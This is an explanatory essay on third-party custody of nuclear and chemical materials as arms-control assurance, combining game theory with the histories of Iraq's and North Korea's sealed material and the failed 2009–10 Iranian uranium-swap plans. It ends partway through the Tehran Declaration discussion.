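# Third-party custody of dangerous materials as assurance: Iran's uranium, Syria's chemical weapons, nuclear fuel banks and the proposals for AI

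## How can handing material to an outsider make a promise believable?

In third-party custody, a state hands physical control of dangerous material to another state or an international body, which gives other governments more reason to believe its promise about that material. A government that has renounced nuclear weapons can ship its enriched uranium abroad or let inspectors lock it in a store at home, and one that has renounced chemical weapons can hand over its stocks for destruction. This form of arms control dates back at least to 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority control every dangerous stage of nuclear work and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments have since tried custody of uranium, plutonium and chemical agents, with mixed results. Researchers have also begun to ask whether it could work for artificial intelligence. In *Demonstrating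 Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) sketch a scheme in which the United States would house AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

The depositor is the state that gives up control of the material, and the custodian is the state or body that holds it. The depositor can keep title (legal ownership) while the custodian has possession, much as a bank's customer still owns the jewels in the vault. A release rule sets the conditions under which the custodian returns or destroys the material, or the depositor forfeits it. If the rule binds both the depositor and its rivals, the arrangement is an escrow.

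### Two governments, two fears

Suppose one government promises another that it will never build a nuclear bomb. The second government would like to believe the promise, and would lift sanctions or call off an attack in return, but the promise is easy to make and the first government might gain by breaking it. Within a country, courts solve much of this problem. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, since few people would lend to a borrower whom no court could reach. There is no such court between states. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that the lack of an international sovereign makes it hard even for states satisfied with the status quo to reach goals they know they share.

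Game theorists model the difficulty of making a promise believable with the Trust Game, which *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses as the starting point for a survey of remedies. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each side gets 0 without a deal and 2 from a deal that both keep. If the would-be bomb-builder takes the benefits of the deal and cheats, it gets 5 and its rival loses 4. The rival expects cheating because 5 is more than 2, so it refuses the deal, and both get 0 instead of 2.

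The state giving up the material also has reasons to hesitate. Its enriched uranium is a danger to others but also a bargaining chip, and surrendering it weakens the state's position in later negotiations. The American political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell made commitment problems of this kind a standard explanation of war. Patell and Guest cite Powell's 2006 article as the canonical example of how a shift in power can cause bargaining to collapse into conflict even when each side has complete information about the other. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938.

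Pauly studies a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A coercing state needs its target to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not, but steps that make the threat more credible tend to make the assurance less so. Published counts put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the method. Pauly argues that the usual explanation for the failures, that the threats were too weak or too mild, does not account for targets that expected to suffer whatever they did. He gives three reasons for that expectation. The coercer may have other demands and keep up the pressure to win them. Other coercers, with their own interests, may strike even if this one holds back. And a concession can expose past misdeeds and so invite new threats. Iraq in the 1990s is one of his examples. It destroyed its weapons programmes without fully disclosing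 them, and its leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would end the embargo. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to do without inspectors.

Libya shows that assurance can persuade a government to disarm but may be worth little later. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear programme. By Pauly's account, he suspected throughout the talks that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, and the invasion of Iraq that year made him more suspicious. The two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks and privately showed him what their intelligence services already knew, so he could see that confessing would reveal little. Pauly credits assurance with closing the 2003 deal, which seems right. But eight years later American and British air power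 helped to topple Qaddafi, and any government since asked to give up its material can conclude that doing so may not protect it.

Moving the material into custody, out of the depositor's reach, directly eases the rival's fear, but it eases the depositor's only if the rules for releasing the material also constrain the rival, for instance by returning it if promised sanctions relief fails to arrive.

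### The materials and the inspectors

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants, most of which now use centrifuges, raise that share. Uranium below 20 percent U-235 is called low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade material is usually around 90 percent.

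These percentages mislead newcomers because most of the enrichment work comes early. It takes about 140 kg of natural uranium to hold 1 kg of U-235, but only 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent and 1.1 kg at 90 percent. A plant that has reached 20 percent has therefore removed nearly all the unwanted uranium and, by the usual measure of enrichment effort, done about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapon grade. Making ordinary reactor fuel takes well over half of that work. This is why negotiators care about stocks of material that can't be used directly in a bomb, and why shipping them away can matter. Downblending, which means diluting enriched uranium with uranium of a lower grade, undoes the same work without moving the material.

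Analysts summarize a state's position by its breakout time, an estimate of how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a working weapon and a missile to carry it takes longer. The estimate is based only on what analysts know about, so it can be badly wrong if there is an undeclared remainder, meaning material that the depositor kept back and did not report.

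Two international bodies do most of the checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna since 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards. Its inspectors audit records, measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and report to a board of member governments, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. The agency's 1956 Statute also lets it, in some circumstances, require states to deposit surplus fissile material with it, and it must return the material promptly when the owner requests it for approved uses. The idea of custody with a right of return is therefore as old as the agency. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took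 effect in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under the organisation's supervision. Both bodies can report violations, such as a broken seal, but they have no armies to enforce the rules, and governments decide how to respond.

### Buying time

Schelling mentions two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes but cannot bind each other to the agreement. They may have to ruin the island. Neither then needs to trust the other, because military use of the island has become impossible, or at least slow.

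Custody of uranium seldom makes a bomb impossible, since the depositor keeps its scientists and usually its centrifuges. It does make the bomb slower, and the delay protects others on one condition:

time to rebuild > time to detect + time to respond

Suppose a state owns 1,000 kg of enriched uranium and needs 250 kg of it as raw material for one bomb. Its plants can make another 25 kg a month, and enriching 250 kg to weapon grade takes a month. With the whole stock at home, its breakout time, the time it needs to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, is one month. If it ships 950 kg abroad and keeps 50 kg, it needs eight months to make the missing 200 kg and a ninth to enrich the 250 kg to weapon grade. If inspectors would notice within one month, and other governments would need three more to agree on a response and carry it out, the response would be complete five months before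 the state had the material for a bomb. A state that understands this timeline has little reason to start rebuilding its stock.

With the same numbers, the arrangement can fail in three ways. First, the state may have hidden 150 kg that it never declared. It is then only 50 kg short, and needs two months of production plus the last month of enrichment. That makes three months, less than the four that the others need. Second, the state may declare everything honestly but later install better centrifuges that make 75 kg a month. It can then replace the 200 kg in under three months, and its total time falls to about 3.7 months. Third, the state may keep the same uranium and centrifuges but find pretexts to keep inspectors out, so that detection takes seven months. The others then need ten months and have nine. In all three cases the material in custody is untouched, but the others no longer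 have enough time.

The inequality also doesn't account for whether anyone would use the time. Detection with five months to spare helps only if some government is prepared to act in those months, and the depositor will judge for itself whether any government is.

### Putting something at stake

Custody can also work as a pledge. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper couldn't rely on the promise. The prisoner can make it believable by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of his captor, because each could then expose the other. Schelling connects such devices with the ancient custom of exchanging hostages, and describes the nuclear balance of terror as a massive modern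 version of it.

Raub puts the idea into the Trust Game by adding a move at the start, in which the player who might cheat can post a hostage that he loses if, and only if, he abuses the other's trust. The hostage binds him if it is worth more to him than the difference between cheating and keeping faith. In Raub's simple model forfeiture after cheating is certain. Between states it never is, so the condition needs a probability. Write D for the value of the deposit to the depositor, G for the extra gain from cheating, and p for the chance that a cheat loses the deposit. A cheat gains G and expects to lose p times D, so honesty pays when

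p × D > G

With the invented payoffs above, G is 5 minus 2, or 3. If the deposit is worth 8 to its owner and the chance of forfeiture is one half, the expected loss is 4. That exceeds G, so the rival can trust the promise. If the chance falls to 0.3, perhaps because the custodian is the depositor's ally, the expected loss is only 2.4, and the same deposit is no longer enough to make the promise believable.

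Raub lists several things that the simple model leaves out, including losses that occur without anyone cheating. An employer may lose its investment in a new employee who falls ill, for example, though the model allows only for his quitting. Similarly, a depositor may keep its word and still lose its material because the custodian misreads an accident or finds its own reasons to hold on. If the chance of this is q, an honest depositor expects to lose q × D, and the condition tightens to (p − q) × D > G. With q at 0.2 and p still at one half, the deposit must be worth more than 10 to deter cheating. An honest depositor would then expect to lose more than 2, which is all the deal was worth to it. On these figures, no deposit of any size both deters a cheat and attracts an honest state. A more reliable custodian can repair the arrangement, but a larger deposit cannot, because it also raises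 the honest state's expected loss.

Perhaps this is why states do not pledge everything they have. Raub notes that the simple model wrongly predicts that people will be willing to post hostages of enormous value.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to ordinary commerce. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. Most custody arrangements lack this reciprocity. The depositor hands over physical material, usually in return for sanctions relief that a later government can quickly reverse. A stricter escrow would require both sides to deposit something.

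Raub also takes two distinctions from Williamson's later work. The first is between a hostage's value to its owner and its value to whoever holds it. Only the value to the owner deters cheating. The value to the holder can serve as compensation if the owner does cheat, though it also gives the holder a motive to keep what it should return. The second distinction is between binding, where a deposit changes the depositor's incentives, and screening, where it reveals the depositor's intentions. Handing over uranium can reveal intentions because a state with no plans for a bomb gives up less by doing so than a state that has such plans. But a state with undeclared uranium can part with its declared stock as readily as an honest one.

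Uranium and nerve agents are poor collateral because their market value is too low. Reactor-grade uranium sells for a few million dollars a tonne, far less than a frightened government might pay for a bomb, and chemical weapons have no lawful market. Custody of either must therefore work mainly by delaying a government that breaks its promise. A deposit is serious collateral only when it is valuable for something besides weapons, as AI chips are.

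### Who can be talked out of it

A third party can make a promise believable, but the promise then depends on the third party refusing to cancel it. Schelling illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer who would pay $20,000 if he had to makes a binding bet with an outsider that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does, and shows the seller the contract. The seller can then bargain with the outsider instead, offering him a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the outsider with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all out costs too much, or with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

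A state that acts as custodian has other business with both parties, such as trade, arms sales and votes in the Security Council. The depositor can offer it something to return the material early, and the depositor's rivals can offer it something to refuse a return that the rule requires. An international body has less to gain from such offers, but it depends on its members for money and backing. Several custodians, each holding a share, would be harder to sway but slower to act when they should.

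What triggers the rule also matters a great deal. Schelling advises that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement and should attach to visible deeds, so a rule might punish carrying weapons rather than using them. After an offence, both sides would often prefer to overlook it, and a vague rule lets them. For custody, triggers such as enrichment above a stated percentage, the expulsion of inspectors or a missed delivery date would therefore work much better than "bad faith", which is too open to judgement. Precise rules also have a drawback, since a state that means to cheat can stay just inside them.

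Schelling also advises cutting the bargain into pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, whoever gives first has to trust the other to follow. If they instead alternate many small payments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Material can likewise leave a country in batches, each in return for a share of the sanctions relief. This especially helps with the depositor's fear, because the depositor keeps some leverage until the end. But its rivals don't get the full delay until the last batch leaves.

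### Five forms of custody

Governments have used or proposed five main forms of third-party custody. They differ in where the material is held, who owns it, what triggers its release, and how easily the depositor can restore what it had before the handover.

| Form | Location | Title | Release rule | Reversibility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | Depositor's own territory, under inspectors' seals and cameras | Stays with the depositor | Inspectors lift the seals when the agreement allows | Very high; the depositor can break the seals itself | North Korea's spent reactor fuel after 1994 |
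| Deposited abroad with a right of return | A custodian state | Stays with the depositor | Material goes home if the other side fails to deliver | Moderate; it depends on the custodian's good faith | The 2010 plan to hold Iranian LEU in Turkey, which never took effect |
| Exchanged abroad | A recipient state, permanently | Passes to the recipient | None after the swap; the depositor receives natural uranium or reactor fuel | Low for the material itself, but the depositor can enrich again | Iran's 2015 shipment to Russia |
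| Removed for destruction | Abroad or at sea, until destruction | Ends with the material | None | None for the material; the know-how remains | Syria's declared chemical weapons, 2013–14 |
| Supply reserve | A store that the reserve's owner controls | Belongs to the owner until sale | The owner sells fuel to a state that has lost its supplier and meets the conditions | High for the owner, which can refill or close the store | The IAEA's LEU bank in Kazakhstan |

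Unlike the other arrangements, the supply reserve backs a promise made to the country under suspicion, which deposits nothing. Others set fuel aside so that the country can believe their promise to keep its reactors running, in the hope that it will then see no need for its own enrichment plants.

Among the other four, the features that reassure the depositor are largely the ones that worry its rivals. A right of return protects a state from being disarmed and then abandoned, but it also gives a state that changes its mind a legal claim on the material. Destruction leaves nothing to reclaim, but it also removes the one thing the depositor could have withheld if the other side broke its word, which was Qaddafi's position after 2003. Sealing in place requires the least of the depositor because the material stays on its own territory, where the seal can be cut in an afternoon. The seal provides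 a warning, so its value depends almost entirely on how much work remains between breaking it and having a weapon, and on what other governments do once the inspectors report the breach.

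## What happens when the material is sealed but stays in the country?

During the 1990s the IAEA held nuclear material in custody inside Iraq and North Korea, two countries it had good reason to distrust. It removed Iraq's declared weapon-usable uranium from the country within three years. North Korea's used reactor fuel stayed in the country under seal for eight years, until the government cut the seals, expelled the inspectors and extracted enough plutonium for several bombs.

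The classic IAEA seal is a loop of wire whose ends meet inside a small metal cap. An inspector threads the wire through the fastening of a door or container, so that nobody can open it without breaking the loop. The inside of each cap has its own pattern of marks. An inspector later brings the cap back to Vienna, where technicians compare the pattern with a stored image. Cameras cover what seals can't, such as the surface of a storage pond. With both, inspectors don't have to measure all the material again at every visit. But unless a camera transmits its pictures, nobody outside the country learns that a wire has been cut until an inspector next visits.

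### Iraq's plan to divert its reactor fuel

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The IAEA knew only what it learned from two visits a year to Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the team the agency later sent to Iraq. The stores at Tuwaitha included highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors.

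Bruno Pellaud, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, described the danger of such stores in the IAEA Bulletin (1994). A government could openly build up weapon-usable material under inspection, then divert it only when its experts were sure they could turn it into a bomb very quickly. Iraq attempted this in 1990, before its experts were ready. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), the leadership gave the order in mid-August, soon after invading Kuwait, and wanted a bomb within six months. The fuel it planned to divert contained 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 175 elements, at an average enrichment of about 84 percent.

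Iraqi engineers refitted shielded rooms at Tuwaitha to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium. They planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the fresh and lightly used ones, which are the safest to handle. They intended to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, but the plant was not ready until mid-January. The 107 fresh and lightly used elements held about 26 kg of HEU. At the planned pace, the engineers would have finished processing them by early May, roughly when the next routine inspection would have been due.

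Allied bombing began on 17 January 1991 and wrecked the building. By then Iraq had cut the ends off one fuel element but had extracted no uranium. Inspectors later concluded that it could not have met its six-month deadline, though several thought it might have had a device by the middle or end of 1991. The agency learned of the scheme only after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected. In 1990 no physical barrier kept Iraq from the fuel, and inspections might not have revealed a diversion until six months after it happened, about as long as Iraq planned to take to extract the uranium.

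### From custody to removal

The Security Council imposed much harsher terms after the war. Its *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Iraq had to place everything usable in a nuclear weapon under the IAEA's exclusive control, "for custody and removal", and accept urgent inspections, including at sites it had not declared. The embargo on its exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this and had also given up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. The IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993) explains that Resolution 707, adopted later in 1991, took away Iraq's title to the material due for removal.

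Removing the fuel took almost three years. The fresh and lightly used fuel left in three shipments between November 1991 and June 1992, according to the digest of agency reports in the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The heavily used fuel was harder to remove. The IAEA asked governments with nuclear weapons to find contractors and received only one proposal, from Russia's atomic energy ministry, with which it signed a contract in June 1993.

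Some of this fuel lay under the rubble of a bombed reactor. The rest was in water-filled concrete tanks that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland about 5 km from Tuwaitha during the war. Three IAEA staff members described the operation in the IAEA Bulletin. Workers lifted each assembly into a shielded cask, washed out the debris and loaded it into a transport cask weighing about 23 tons. Two flights, in December 1993 and February 1994, carried 208 assemblies to Russia for reprocessing, the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from used fuel. A plant at Chelyabinsk then had to dilute the recovered uranium for sale under IAEA supervision. The UN's *U.N. Completes Removal Of Nuclear Material From Iraq* (1994) puts the cost at $25 million.

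Until those flights, the remaining HEU was in the agency's custody on Iraqi soil, and Iraq had already shown that it could move the fuel. The agency's staff wrote that Iraq had moved it to protect it from the bombing. Albright counts the move as partial evidence that Iraq meant to resume the crash programme after the war, and both explanations could be true.

Iraq also took documents back from IAEA custody by force in September 1991 and held them for about six hours. It later said it had used the time to remove the papers on weapon design. Fuel would have been much harder to exploit. A worker close to an open tank could have received up to one sievert of radiation an hour, which would probably add up to a fatal dose in about five hours. More importantly, Iraq no longer had anywhere to process the fuel. Bombing had ruined the plant at Tuwaitha, and the inspectors later destroyed the laboratory-scale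 reprocessing equipment and more than 50,000 square metres of floor space at nuclear sites.

The inspectors stayed to watch for a new programme. By August 1996 they had made more than 600 monitoring visits in two years, most of them unannounced. Their cameras could send pictures to Baghdad by radio and, by then, to Vienna by satellite, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The inspectors left in December 1998. In 1993 testimony cited by Albright, the CIA had estimated that without sanctions and inspections Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. Albright adds that material obtained illicitly abroad could cut this to less than a year. HEU left in Iraq would presumably have had the same effect, so the difference between the two estimates is a fair measure of how much time the flights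 to Russia added.

### The uranium that stayed at Tuwaitha

The removal order covered only weapon-usable material, so about 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium stayed at Tuwaitha, where they had been under seal since 1991, according to the IAEA (2003). Iraq could not have turned this uranium into a bomb quickly because it had no working enrichment plant. Albright calculates that 49 linked centrifuges, about the number Iraq was building in 1990, could have made some 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from low-enriched feed. He assumes a bomb needs 15 kg, which would have taken ten years to make with 49 centrifuges and one year with 500.

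The Security Council's inspectors were absent from Iraq for nearly four years after 1998. When they returned and checked the store in December 2002, the uranium was still in the agency's records, and they sealed the buildings again. They left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. The fall of the government left the store exposed, and looters broke in during the disorder. The agency learned of the looting from press reports.

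A team reached the site in June and found some of the seals gone. In one of the two buildings, many containers were missing and uranium compounds covered a large part of the floor. The team recovered most of the material, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement between the Republic of Iraq* (2003) estimates that at least 10 kg could have been lost, a few grams from each of about 200 emptied containers. The looters apparently wanted the containers. According to Nuclear Engineering International, local people dumped the uranium on the ground and used the containers for other things.

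The agency judged that the lost material posed no proliferation risk, so the loss mainly harmed health and confidence in the store. But HEU could have been lost the same way if the IAEA had left any there. Sealing in place relies on the depositor's own government to guard the material, and inspectors cannot protect it if that government collapses. The United States later removed 1.77 tonnes of the low-enriched uranium, and a shipment of Iraqi uranium reached Montreal in July 2008, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative chronology.

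### North Korea's fuel rods

In North Korea the danger was plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A state with used fuel and a reprocessing plant can make a bomb without enriching uranium. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. It would not let the IAEA set aside selected rods that might have revealed how much plutonium the country had already made. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency's position that June was that it could safeguard the material North Korea had declared but could not tell whether the declaration was complete. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang reopened talks, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

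North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually to dismantle them. The United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The two governments agreed to store the spent fuel rods safely and then dispose of them without reprocessing them in North Korea.

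The rods were supposed to leave the country only late in the sequence, when key nuclear components for the first new reactor began to arrive. Those components could not arrive until North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its past plutonium production, which the agency expected to take years. North Korea delayed doing so, the reactor project ran far behind schedule, and the condition for shipping the rods was never met. The delay benefited North Korea because the rods were its best bargaining chip. Had it shipped them first, it would have had little leverage if the reactors were not delivered.

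The rods' magnesium-alloy cladding was also corroding in the storage pond, so they needed attention before anyone could move them safely. American technicians and North Koreans packed them into sealed canisters between 1996 and 2000. Inspectors lived near the site, and their seals and cameras would reveal at once any attempt to remove the canisters or restart the reprocessing plant. The arrangement did not cover anything elsewhere in the country. It also did little to physically prevent North Korea from reprocessing the rods, because the pond was in the same complex as the intact reprocessing plant, and years of cooling had made the rods less radioactive and easier to handle.

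The deal broke down in the autumn of 2002. In October, American officials visiting Pyongyang told their hosts they knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and reported that the North Koreans had admitted it. The United States called the programme a breach of the Agreed Framework, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea's 1992 agreement with the South, which ruled out enrichment. North Korea denied admitting it and accused the United States of breaking the deal first. The first reactor was years late, and work on its foundations had begun only that August. The United States had also promised in the framework to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, yet President Bush had placed North Korea in an "axis of evil". In November the American-led consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries.

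Both complaints had substance. North Korea showed American visitors a hall of working centrifuges in 2010, so the suspicion about enrichment was well founded, though how far the programme had got by 2002 is still disputed. The reactors were late, partly because of North Korea's own conduct.

On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced it was ending the freeze and asked the IAEA to take away its seals and cameras. Ten days later it began removing them itself, and by 24 December it had cut the seals on the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant. The last inspectors left on 31 December. In January it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later that year it said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of June. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited in January 2004 and found the pond empty. Outside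 estimates put the plutonium in the rods at 25 to 30 kg, enough for roughly half a dozen bombs. North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The world knew about the broken seals within hours and then had about six months before North Korea finished reprocessing. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action. The United States was about to invade Iraq, and China and South Korea opposed anything that might lead to war on the Korean peninsula.

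### Sealing compared with removal

If North Korea had shipped the rods abroad in 2000, once they were in their canisters, it would have had to make new plutonium after the breakdown. It restarted the reactor in February 2003 and unloaded it about two years later. By outside estimates, the fuel then contained somewhat more than 10 kg of plutonium. Removal would therefore have deprived North Korea of the 25 to 30 kg in the old rods and delayed its next supply by about two years. It would not have affected the enrichment programme or any plutonium that North Korea had separated before 1992 and hidden.

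That comparison assumes that North Korea would have agreed to removal in 1994, and it probably wouldn't have. Iraq gave up its fuel because it had lost a war and could not sell its oil until it complied. North Korea had not been defeated, and it accepted seals because it could break them if the United States did not keep its side of the deal. Iran is now offering to keep its uranium at home under inspection for a similar reason. The United States got eight years in which Yongbyon produced no new plutonium, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building. Most of that benefit came from the freeze on the reactors, but there would have been no freeze without an acceptable arrangement for the rods.

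The low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha was tolerable under seal because Iraq had no centrifuges to enrich it further. North Korea's rods, however, were near a working reprocessing plant, which the Agreed Framework did not require it to finish dismantling until the new reactors were complete. Had the deal required North Korea to dismantle that plant first, the rods could have stayed in their pond at much less risk. But North Korea might well have refused, because it would have lost the power to retaliate quickly if the United States broke its word.

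## Why did the 2009–10 plans to hold Iran's uranium abroad fail?

In October 2009 the United States, France, Russia and the IAEA asked Iran to send low-enriched uranium abroad and wait about a year to receive fuel for a medical reactor in return. Iran objected to the wait. In May 2010 it accepted a version in which Turkey would hold the uranium until the fuel arrived. By then Iran had enriched so much more uranium that it could have shipped the agreed amount and still had enough for a bomb if enriched further. The Western governments rejected the offer, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions.

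### One shipment for two purposes

The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in 1967, makes isotopes for hospitals. Since 1993 it had run on Argentine fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, and in June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. In October, American officials thought the reactor had enough fuel for another 12 to 18 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Response to LEU Fuel Deal Unclear*. Iran was also enriching uranium to below 5 percent at Natanz, although the Security Council had demanded that it stop. Iran had no obvious civilian use for this uranium, since Russia had already supplied the first fuel for its only power reactor.

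Under the proposal, Iran would ship 1,200 kg of its uranium to Russia in a single batch by the end of 2009, Russia would enrich it to about 20 percent, and France would make it into fuel plates. The first plates would reach Tehran within about a year and the rest later. According to Barzashka and Oelrich's *Iran Fuel Negotiations*, the 1,200 kg figure came from the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, needed to make 120 kg of fuel, enough to run the reactor for about 20 years. By coincidence, it is also about the amount Iran would have needed to make one crude bomb. The uranium would return more highly enriched, but in an aluminium alloy that Iran would have to break down chemically before it could enrich the uranium further.

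Iran agreed to the idea in principle on 1 October, at a meeting in Geneva with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany. Talks in Vienna followed, and on 23 October the United States, France and Russia accepted the IAEA's draft. Iran asked for more time and never accepted the draft.

### The year without uranium or fuel

Iran would have had neither its uranium nor the fuel for about a year, and its history with France gave it a particular reason to worry about that. In the 1970s it had lent France $1 billion to help build the Eurodif enrichment plant. After the 1979 revolution it stopped paying for the fuel it had ordered and asked for its money back, and when it later wanted fuel, France refused. Iran's envoy raised this history in the Vienna talks. At home, the speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, guessed that the Americans had made a secret deal to take the uranium away.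 Mir Hossein Mousavi, the opposition candidate in that year's disputed presidential election, said the plan would ruin the work of thousands of scientists.

Iran was offered a legally binding supply agreement with the IAEA, political guarantees from the governments involved and President Obama's public support, according to *Statement by U.S. Ambassador Glyn Davies to IAEA Board of Governors* (Davies, 2010). But Iran wanted a "100 percent guarantee", and its foreign ministry said a simultaneous exchange inside Iran would be one form of it, according to GPS Daily's *Nuclear fuel swap inside Iran not an option*. Under a version that Iranian media published in November, the IAEA would seal 400 kg of uranium inside Iran until the matching fuel arrived, then do the same with another 400 kg.

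A simultaneous exchange would have removed Iran's risk, but also most of what its rivals hoped to gain. The uranium would have stayed in Iran during the year France spent making the fuel, when the United States wanted to negotiate without worrying that Iran could quickly build a bomb. Iran could also have called off the exchange at any point before the fuel arrived, as Obama later pointed out. Seals on the uranium would have given little reassurance, because North Korea had cut the seals at Yongbyon seven years earlier.

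Iran also suggested shipping the uranium in batches, which can limit what either side risks at each step. But BASIC's *Iran Update Number 138* (2009) describes a plan in which Iran would export its uranium only after receiving the fuel, so its rivals would have carried the risk. A diplomat from a developing country told Reuters that Iran also preferred batches because it did not want to lose its main bargaining chip before talks on the larger issues.

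Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted to get the uranium out of Iran without giving it to a government that Iran distrusted. He proposed to "park it in another state, then later bring in the fuel". He suggested Turkey, with the IAEA keeping custody. Turkey borders Iran and belongs to NATO, the American-led alliance, and ElBaradei said that all the parties trusted it. Turkey's energy minister said that his country had "no problem" storing the material. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Fuel Swaps v Escrow* (2009), pointed out that the two sides' ideas were compatible. The uranium could wait in Turkey and be exchanged there in stages, with each batch going on to Russia as fresh fuel arrived.

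Iran did not take up the offer that winter. On 9 February 2010 it began enriching some of its stock to 20 percent. It said it needed the uranium for the reactor, though it could not make the fuel plates. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said Iran would stop if Western countries supplied the fuel.

### The Tehran Declaration

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, revived the Turkish plan in spring 2010. On 20 April Obama wrote to Lula, urging him to impress on Iran the opportunity to "escrow" its uranium in Turkey. On 17 May the foreign ministers of Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed a declaration in Tehran, which the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010). Five of its ten paragraphs are relevant here.

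In the fourth paragraph the signatories called for all sides to refrain from "measures, actions and rhetorical statements" that would jeopardise Iran's rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the fifth, Iran agreed to deposit 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA could both send observers to monitor it. Under the sixth, Iran would notify the IAEA within seven days, which it did, and then negotiate a written agreement with the United States, France, Russia and the IAEA, together the Vienna Group. In the seventh, the signatories said that under this agreement Iran was ready to hand over the uranium within one month and the Vienna Group should deliver all 120 kg of fuel within a year. Under the eighth, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request if the declaration's provisions "are not respected".

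This arrangement came closer to a true escrow than any other that governments have negotiated for uranium or chemical weapons. A third country would have held the uranium while Iran kept title, and a written rule provided for its return if the other side failed to deliver. Iran had also dropped its demand for a simultaneous exchange, which had stalled the 2009 talks. However, the release rule favoured Iran much more than the earlier versions had.

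| Plan | Where the uranium waits | Custody and title | When Iran gets the uranium back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna draft, October 2009 | Russia, which would enrich it further | IAEA custody | Only as finished reactor fuel |
| ElBaradei's Turkish plan, November 2009 | Turkey | IAEA custody | If the other parties fail to deliver the fuel |
| Tehran Declaration, May 2010 | Turkey | Held in Turkey, with Iranian and IAEA observers; title stays with Iran | When Iran asks, if the declaration's provisions "are not respected" |

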